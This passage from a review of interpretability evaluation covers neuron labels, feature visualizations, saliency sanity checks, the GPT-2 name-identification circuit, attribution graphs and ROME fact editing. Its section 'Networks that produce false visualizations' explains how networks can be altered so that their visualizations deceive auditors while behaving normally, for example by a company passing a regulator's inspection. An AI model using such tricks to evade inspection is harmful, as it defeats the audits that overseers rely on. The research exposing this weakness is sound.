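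### When reuse is harmless and what splitting repairs

Reusing data does little harm when there is a lot of it and few choices to make. If the thousand worthless labels were tested on a thousand examples instead of ten, the best would typically fit only about 55% of them, too few to be convincing.

Reusing the same data is also safe when the way it was selected can't bias the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of choosing a brain region by its anatomy, before looking at its activity. Similarly, a researcher who picks features at random can use all the text to measure how well their labels fit. Someone who picks the features with the best-scoring labels and then reports the average of those same scores is double dipping. When researchers can't avoid a circular result, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest marking it in the figure itself. Interpretability researchers could likewise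 note in a caption that the sentences shown suggested the label.

Researchers usually fix this by splitting the data, forming the label on one part and testing it on the other. If each of the thousand worthless labels must fit at least nine of the first ten examples and then at least nine of ten new ones, the expected number that pass falls from eleven to about 0.1. A good label that fits 90% of all examples would pass the second test about 74% of the time. With little data, researchers can use cross-validation, where they set aside a small part for testing, select on the rest, and repeat this with a different part each time. They have to redo the selection in every round. In the brain-scan demonstration, the researchers split their data only after choosing the voxels.

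Splitting the examples in two only guards against a label that fits by chance. If the baking neuron's 100 strongest excerpts are divided into halves, both halves are about baking, so the label passes. To expose the label's errors, the held-out test needs excerpts that activate the neuron weakly and excerpts about baking chosen without regard to activation. It should also include excerpts from a second dataset, since BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning between datasets.

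Running a model on more text is cheap, but judging whether a label applies to each input can be expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies mostly showed paid raters only a neuron's top-activating images. Having raters check every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for a single label. Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, so most of their positive ratings for a rare concept would be mistaken. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, they would report lizards in about 130 images without one for each image that has one.

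They showed raters more of the images likely to affect the result, gave each of those images less weight to compensate, and allowed for rating errors when combining the answers. This cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The estimates are still rough. The supplement to a later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), gives an expected error of 20% to 25% in each correlation with three raters and 180 images per neuron.

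Held-out examples also stop providing an independent test of a label once they have been used to revise it. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the labels after seeing how the neurons responded. This is a sensible way to improve labels, but the revised labels need to be tested on new examples.

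## Feature visualizations and saliency maps in vision models

The BERT study showed that what people infer from a list of top-activating examples depends on the dataset. Feature visualization appeared to avoid this problem because it generates images from scratch. Researchers spent about a decade improving these images before anyone measured how well they help people predict what a neuron responds to.

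### How a program computes the image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the version that most later studies tested. The program starts with random noise and works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this 2,560 times:

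new image = old image + step size × ∂(activation)/∂(image)

This procedure is called gradient ascent. For a toy neuron with activation 3p − q, where p and q are the brightnesses of two pixels, the program brightens the first pixel to white and darkens the second to black. In practice, researchers usually maximize a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. The experiments below treat each channel as one unit.

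Without constraints, gradient ascent produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints that favor more natural images. Some penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image between steps. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, which strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. A third approach uses another model that has learned what photographs look like, and it gives the most realistic results. However, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear which parts of the resulting image came from the network under study.

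Researchers have a good reason to impose the constraints, since the noise patterns don't occur in real photographs. But the constraints also make the published image depend partly on the researchers' ideas about what an image should look like.

### Causes and correlations

The main argument for computing images was that they separate what causes a neuron to activate from what accompanies the cause. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs' eyes. Its top-activating photographs will show whole dogs, so a viewer can't tell which part matters. A computed image should show little besides eyes.

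The 2017 article also showed how a single image can mislead. One unit's image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several varied images for the same unit. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur. The researchers wrote that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

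Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article, was less cautious. It said that the researchers could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) detects. Three years later, Olah and colleagues made computed images the first of their seven arguments for curve detectors. They also proposed, in a claim they labeled speculative, that features "can be rigorously studied and understood".

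### What people can predict from the images

In the first experiment of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. The example images were either computed feature visualizations or taken from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

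Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with computed images and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The computed images therefore helped, but people who used them made more than twice as many mistakes as people who used photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

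A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result, with scores of 72% for computed images and 91% for photographs. Papers often print just one computed image per unit. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, they scored about 65% if it was computed and 73% if it was a photograph. People with experience of such networks did no better than others.

The experiment also tested the common suspicion that researchers publish images of only the few units that look clear. Participants did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that the selection of units was the main problem here.

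One might object that photographs had an unfair advantage, since participants had to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is to predict activations, but it leaves open whether computed images are better at revealing causes.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. The patch lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. If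 feature visualizations isolate the cause, someone who has seen them should know which part of the photograph must stay visible.

The researchers assigned 50 online participants to each of five conditions:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Computed images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs with one sharp patch, or a mix of photographs and computed images | 66% to 67% |

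All the displays helped a little, and computed images had no significant advantage over the others. Two simple rules that use no examples scored 63%. One was to choose the copy in which the main object was less covered, and the other to choose the copy whose patch hid the plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

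The test shows that people who look at a computed image don't learn much more about what activates the unit than they would from photographs. It doesn't refute the claim that everything in the image helps to activate the unit. The patches had a fixed size and shape and often couldn't cover exactly the part that matters, so a more precise test might reveal an advantage for computed images.

### Less extreme photographs

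Borowski and colleagues deliberately made their test easy by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of a unit's range, and warned that the results might not hold for less extreme photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) checked this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, as part of a much larger study with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks.

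On the easy version, people scored about 80% with photographs as examples, and they scored higher with photographs than with computed images for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some were much larger or had been trained on 400 million images.

The researchers then repeated the test on two networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of the dataset does. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were computed images. Units that had been easy to predict on the extreme photographs were not necessarily easy to predict on these.

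In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile. The original 82% therefore measures how well people can recognize the few inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and gives little information about the many more that activate it moderately. The label of the hypothetical "baking" neuron had the same weakness.

The harder test could be unfair if a unit responded strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because no set of top examples could prepare people for the moderate cases. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because the units' activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. But activations could taper off smoothly even if different kinds of content produced the strong and moderate ones. In that case, the test would be harder because the top examples leave out what causes moderate activations, which also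 matters to anyone using the images.

### Networks that produce false visualizations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that their feature visualizations showed whatever the researchers wanted, while the networks behaved almost normally on photographs. The method works because gradient ascent starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a real photograph, so a small added classifier can tell its inputs from photographs.

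Suppose F is the activation of a unit that detects feathers and D that of a unit that detects donuts. The classifier's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. With a large constant k, the deceptive unit A can be written as:

- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

With k = 1,000, a photograph of a feather that gives F = 8 and D = 0 makes B zero and C 8, so A responds just as the feather unit F would. During feature visualization, E is 0, which makes C zero and B equal to D. The program can then raise A only by raising D, which means making the image look more like a donut.

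When the researchers did this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the donut unit with a fixed pattern, such as the Mona Lisa. A second method needed no classifier, because computed images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added components that stay at zero within the normal range and take over above it. All 512 units in one layer of another network then produced nearly identical images, with no loss of accuracy.

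Both tricks require modifying the network, so neither shows that ordinary visualizations are false. The tricks matter mainly for audits, where a company that wanted to hide something from a regulator could supply a model modified to pass an inspection of its visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether this will become realistic.

They also looked for a similar separation in an unaltered InceptionV1. Its last layer has one unit for each class of object, so it is clear what each unit should detect. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and the computed image of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes.

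For computed images the score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, a computed image of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a pizza did. The researchers accept that differences in early layers might be harmless, since these layers respond to simple features such as edges, but they expected a good visualization to match photographs in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

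They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is narrower than that, covering only class units in one network and one way of computing images. A computed image can also be informative even if the network processes it along an unusual route, as the 82% in the first experiment on people suggests. But the result undermines the assumption that an image which strongly activates a unit must do so in the same way as a photograph.

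### What the impossibility proof covers

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a mathematical limit on how accurately someone could predict a unit's activation for a new image from its feature visualization alone. They treat the unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image, and the visualization as the two images where f is highest and lowest, together with the values of f there.

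If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a person can always guess 5 and never be wrong by more than 5. The proof shows that seeing the images that produce the unit's highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a better prediction, even if the person knows that the unit's function f is a neural network. For any unit, another possible unit has the same two images but behaves differently in between, so any prediction will be badly wrong for at least one of them. The images can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require very strong assumptions, such as that f is constant or a straight-line function of a single number.

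This worst-case result shows that a misleading unit could exist, but not that training often produces one. It also requires predictions for every possible image, including meaningless noise, though researchers mostly care about photographs. It assumes that the person has only the two extreme images, but the case for curve detectors also rested on several other kinds of evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues still regard feature visualization as useful, and described it in 2024 as widely used. They recommend using it to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. They also want anyone proposing a new version to report how closely its images follow the path that natural images take through the network.

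### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels in a given image that supposedly mattered for an output, such as the score for "bird". The simplest kind computes the same gradient as feature visualization, but only once and without changing the image. It colors each pixel by how much a small change in its brightness would change the score. These gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers developed variants that look cleaner. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

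In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new maps with the originals. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognizes one should change.

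Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and those from GradCAM, a method that produces coarser maps from a late layer. Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. A bird classifier could plausibly use a bird's outline, so a viewer could easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

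With two other methods, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost. The toy neuron shows how this can happen. Its activation is 3p − q, so its gradient map is always (3, −1). Gradient × input multiplies these values by the pixels' brightness. For an image with p = 0.9 and q = 0, the result is (2.7, 0). If random weights turn the neuron into −2p + q, the result is (−1.8, 0). The sign has flipped, but a picture that shows only the size of each value still highlights the first pixel and leaves the second blank, as in the image itself.

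Edges can appear even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one layer of filters, each covering a few neighboring pixels. Across a uniform area such as a clear sky, the same neurons are active at every position, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Which neurons are active changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filters' weights are.

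In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the training images but could only guess on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge a saliency method, and that methods which fail their tests can't support tasks such as debugging a model.

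### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of these sanity checks depended partly on the choice of images. If an image shows a handwritten digit on a blank background, a correct map should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may do so too. Similar maps from trained and random networks therefore don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the model.

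Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer was more distinctive. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was random. So Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, contrary to the broadest reading of the 2018 result. Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example maps, which are weaker evidence than similarity scores over many images. They still hold that a map must depend on the model it is supposed to explain.

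Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. A method passes if its maps before and after randomization are dissimilar, so a program that ignored the network and printed new random dots each time would get an excellent score. The test therefore favors methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients.

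They also point out that randomizing only the later layers leaves much of the network's processing intact. If the early layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, the lake will have little effect on the later layers, whether those are trained or random, and an accurate map should leave it blank in both cases. This is a good explanation for some of the similarity between the maps, but it can't explain maps that stay the same when every layer is random.

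In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the parts of an image that each map marked as most important and measured how much the network's output changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, almost the reverse of the earlier ranking. Guided Backpropagation's maps may therefore be useful for finding important regions in ordinary photographs, where objects and their edges often matter, even if they reveal little about what a particular network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomized weights.

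Researchers still develop saliency methods, and some now check them with the randomization test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the maps from its new method become less similar to the originals as more layers are randomized, and concludes that the method is sensitive to the model's parameters, which the test can establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also finds low similarity for its own image classifier, but takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The test can't support that conclusion, because a map of random dots would also pass.

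## The circuit diagram of how GPT-2 picks a name

A circuit diagram is meant to show which parts of a network carry out a task and how they pass information to each other, which is more than a saliency map does by marking the parts of an input that mattered. Researchers test these diagrams by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output, which gives stronger evidence than a plausible picture. The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it explains how the model completes one kind of sentence.

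The sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Linguists call Mary the indirect object, so the task is known as indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance with logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next word before it converts them into probabilities:

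logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The logit difference in GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

The circuit consists of attention heads. A head connects each word to the words before it by giving every earlier word a weight, called attention, and passing information forward in proportion to those weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them to seven groups:

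| Group | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Link the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position |
| Induction heads | Also signal that "John" is repeated, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Use these signals to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
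| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Together, the main groups find all the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", which has no right answer. Then they replaced one head's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct one from that head to the output. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was sending useful information along that path.

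Three heads in late layers stood out, giving "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the paths into these name movers revealed four S-inhibition heads. Patching those four made the name movers give more attention to the first "John". The researchers then traced back one more step and found the heads that detect the repetition.

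Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Anyone who had started with this experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers added eight of the replacement heads to the diagram as backup name movers.

### Three tests and their results

To test the circuit, the researchers ran it without the rest of the model. They replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over three-name sentences from the same template. This method, mean ablation, keeps the information that a name should come next but removes information about which name. They then applied three criteria.

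Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model still match after the same heads are removed from both. They matched when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the researchers used a search program to find the most damaging sets, some produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

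Minimality is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a case where removing it made a difference, usually after similar heads had already been removed. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues reported these failures and wrote that the criteria "point to remaining gaps in our understanding". They also left out the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. They skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

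### Sentences in which both names appear twice

The three-step procedure predicts that the model will make more errors if "Mary" is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary between the shopping trip and the gift, so that each name appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This was a real success for the explanation, because it predicted failures on sentences that weren't used to develop it. The researchers concede, though, that someone could have found these failures without knowing about the circuit.

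However, the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of these sentences, and the three-step procedure can't explain that, since it would drop both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences and compared its logit difference with the full model's:

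| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

An explanation of the model shouldn't be better at the task than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's better performance to the ablation, which leaves only the second "John" with a path to the heads that detect repetition. The other paths had seemed unimportant when "Mary" appeared only once. These heads therefore can't detect the repeated "Mary", and the circuit always suppresses "John". The original sentences could not have exposed this, since "John" was the only repeated name in them.

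When the researchers looked for circuits for the new sentences, they found the same heads with some added connections, which they regard as surprisingly good generalization. That is fair for the list of heads, but the procedure that made the diagram easy to understand doesn't describe what the model does with these sentences.

Performance also varies between sets of ordinary prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of the paper's own prompts for this task correctly. A diagram of how the model succeeds does little to explain why it failed on the rest.

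### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. They removed either whole heads or single connections, either at every word or only at the words the diagram specifies. They replaced what they removed with either an average activation or one from a single sentence containing three names. The scores ranged from below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%. The method closest to the diagram, which removed connections at specified words, gave a median well over 100%.

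Even the order of the arithmetic affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% because its errors cancel out. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Their circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts could span about 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

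Some of these differences arise because the methods test different things. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that determine this. Mean ablation leaves that information in place. Miller and colleagues argue that nobody can say which circuit is best for a task without specifying the ablation.

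This matters because other researchers have used the GPT-2 circuit as a benchmark for programs that search for circuits automatically. Miller and colleagues tested three of these programs on tiny artificial models whose workings were known. The programs seemed to miss part of the answer only because the answer key assumed a different kind of ablation. With a matching key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

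### Formal tests and rival circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict statistical tests for an ideal circuit. The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random. The GPT-2 circuit failed all three tests, while circuits that researchers had built into artificial models passed them.

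The circuit did much better against a random baseline, matching the model more closely than most random circuits did, even when those were 90% of the size of the whole model. Shi and colleagues conclude that circuits like this one are far from random parts of the network, though they fall short of the ideal. The researchers could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier minimality result, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

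Many other circuits can also pass the same demanding test as the one a researcher finds. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

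The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, up to four, so the problem may be smaller in language models, which perform many tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that the problem may not occur in large language models, but say that someone would have to show why it disappears.

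Rival circuits are a serious problem for the claim that a diagram shows *how* the model does the task, though they matter little to someone who only wants to predict or control the output, since any circuit that does so will serve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes them to redundancy, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behavior, and recommends more targeted interventions to tell the pathways apart. GPT-2's backup name movers are an example of this redundancy, and the researchers discovered them only because they removed the regular name movers.

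### Two checks of labels that people wrote

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI agents that reproduce circuit explanations and also checked some of the human explanations. Earlier researchers had studied the name task in another small model, Pythia-160M, and labeled one head (2.6) a previous-token head. On 150 examples of ordinary text, this head gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but it describes what the head does on such text less than half the time.

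The other check was more favorable. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads in the GPT-2 circuit, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it passes on. They used the average change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads, and calculated a silhouette score for each head:

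score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.38, the score is 0.08/0.38 ≈ 0.21, which is also the average for the published groups. Random groups scored −0.28. Wang and colleagues' hand-drawn groups therefore reflect a real similarity between heads, though 0.21 is well short of the maximum of 1. In a circuit from GPT-2 Medium, the experts' groups scored only 0.02, again compared with −0.28 for random ones. The test also can't show whether a group has the right name, because interchangeable heads could all be mislabeled in the same way.

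### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Analyzing GPT-2 small head by head took a great deal of manual work. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which a program computes for one prompt at a time. The diagram that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a simplified attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that rebuilds their outputs from a small number of active features.
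2. For the chosen prompt, keep the original model's attention fixed and add a correction wherever the features fail to rebuild an output exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
4. Delete the parts with little influence. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and about a fifth of the behavior explained.

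Researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand.

The corrections make the replacement's output identical to the original's, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Without corrections, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of the prompts that the original got right without high confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement's reconstruction error was 21.7%.

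Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict what happens when someone intervenes in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

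An attribution graph that holds attention fixed shows what information moves from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. The central finding in GPT-2 was how the S-inhibition heads make the name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". An attribution graph of the same sentence could show information flowing from "Mary" to the output and omit that mechanism entirely.

Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction depends on which prompts they tried and what satisfied them, so it isn't a success rate for prompts in general, and they call it difficult to quantify precisely. They chose all the published Haiku cases from their successes and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. A selected example can support that claim.

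The best of these cases have experimental evidence as well as a clear diagram. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Trying to change the planned word at other positions had no effect. This is good evidence of planning in that poem.

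Other interventions in the paper are weaker tests because the method holds some activations fixed while it changes others, so certain effects are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. They also warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it may well miss the computation that matters.

Two months after the papers, Anthropic released software for making these graphs from models with public weights, and wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organizations, have since replicated and extended the work. Replication shows that the method works outside the team that invented it. To find out how often it works, researchers would have to choose the prompts before seeing any graphs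 and report every failure.

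## The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The interventions on GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed activations for one run at a time. A change to the weights is permanent, so anyone can test the edited model afterwards. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered one weight matrix in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then tested it on prompts that the edit had not used. Its output recommended taking a train to Rome to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, and placed the tower across from the Vatican, with the Colosseum a few blocks away.

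The researchers' project page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, presents these answers as a change in what the model knows, under the motto "knowing differs from saying". *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the paper one of the most influential in its part of AI safety research and says many people there were surprised to hear about the method's limitations.

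The demonstration seemed to support three claims:

- The edit changes what the model writes.
- The edit changes what the model knows.
- The edited layer is where the model had stored the fact about Paris.

The claim that an edit changed what the model knows and the claim that it found where the fact was stored each need their own evidence. A model can output "Rome" without changing its answers to questions that depend on the tower's location, and an edit can work in a layer that never stored the fact.

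### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose the layer with a method they call causal tracing. An example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows how it works:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
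3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer.

effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

A large effect means that the restored activation carries information about the answer. In practice, researchers often restore several neighboring layers together.

Across 1,000 facts, two places stood out. One was the late layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the MLP layers had most of the effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLP layers retrieve information about the subject and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. They also suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

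### The rank-one update

Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. The neuron activations for a subject are the key, k, and the layer's output for that key is the value. To get the key for the Eiffel Tower, the program averages the activations over short texts that end with its name. It then searches for a new value, v, that makes "Rome" likely, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". The new matrix is:

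new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

For the key k, the update adds exactly the difference between the old value and the new one. It also adds some of that change for other keys, depending on how much they overlap with k. The matrix C summarizes the keys in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ reduces the change for the most common ones. "Rank-one" means that everything the update adds to the output points in one direction, Λ, and only the amount varies.

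Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output is a single number, positive for Paris and negative for Rome, and that C can be ignored. If W = (1, 1) and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), the output is 1. Changing it to −1 requires adding (−2, 0) to W, which makes W = (−1, 1). For a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8), the output falls from 1.4 to 0.2, so the landmark stays in Paris. A landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6) moves to Rome too, because its output falls from 1.4 to −0.2.

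Meng and colleagues tested for such side effects with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. They inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL and 2,000 into GPT-J, one at a time:

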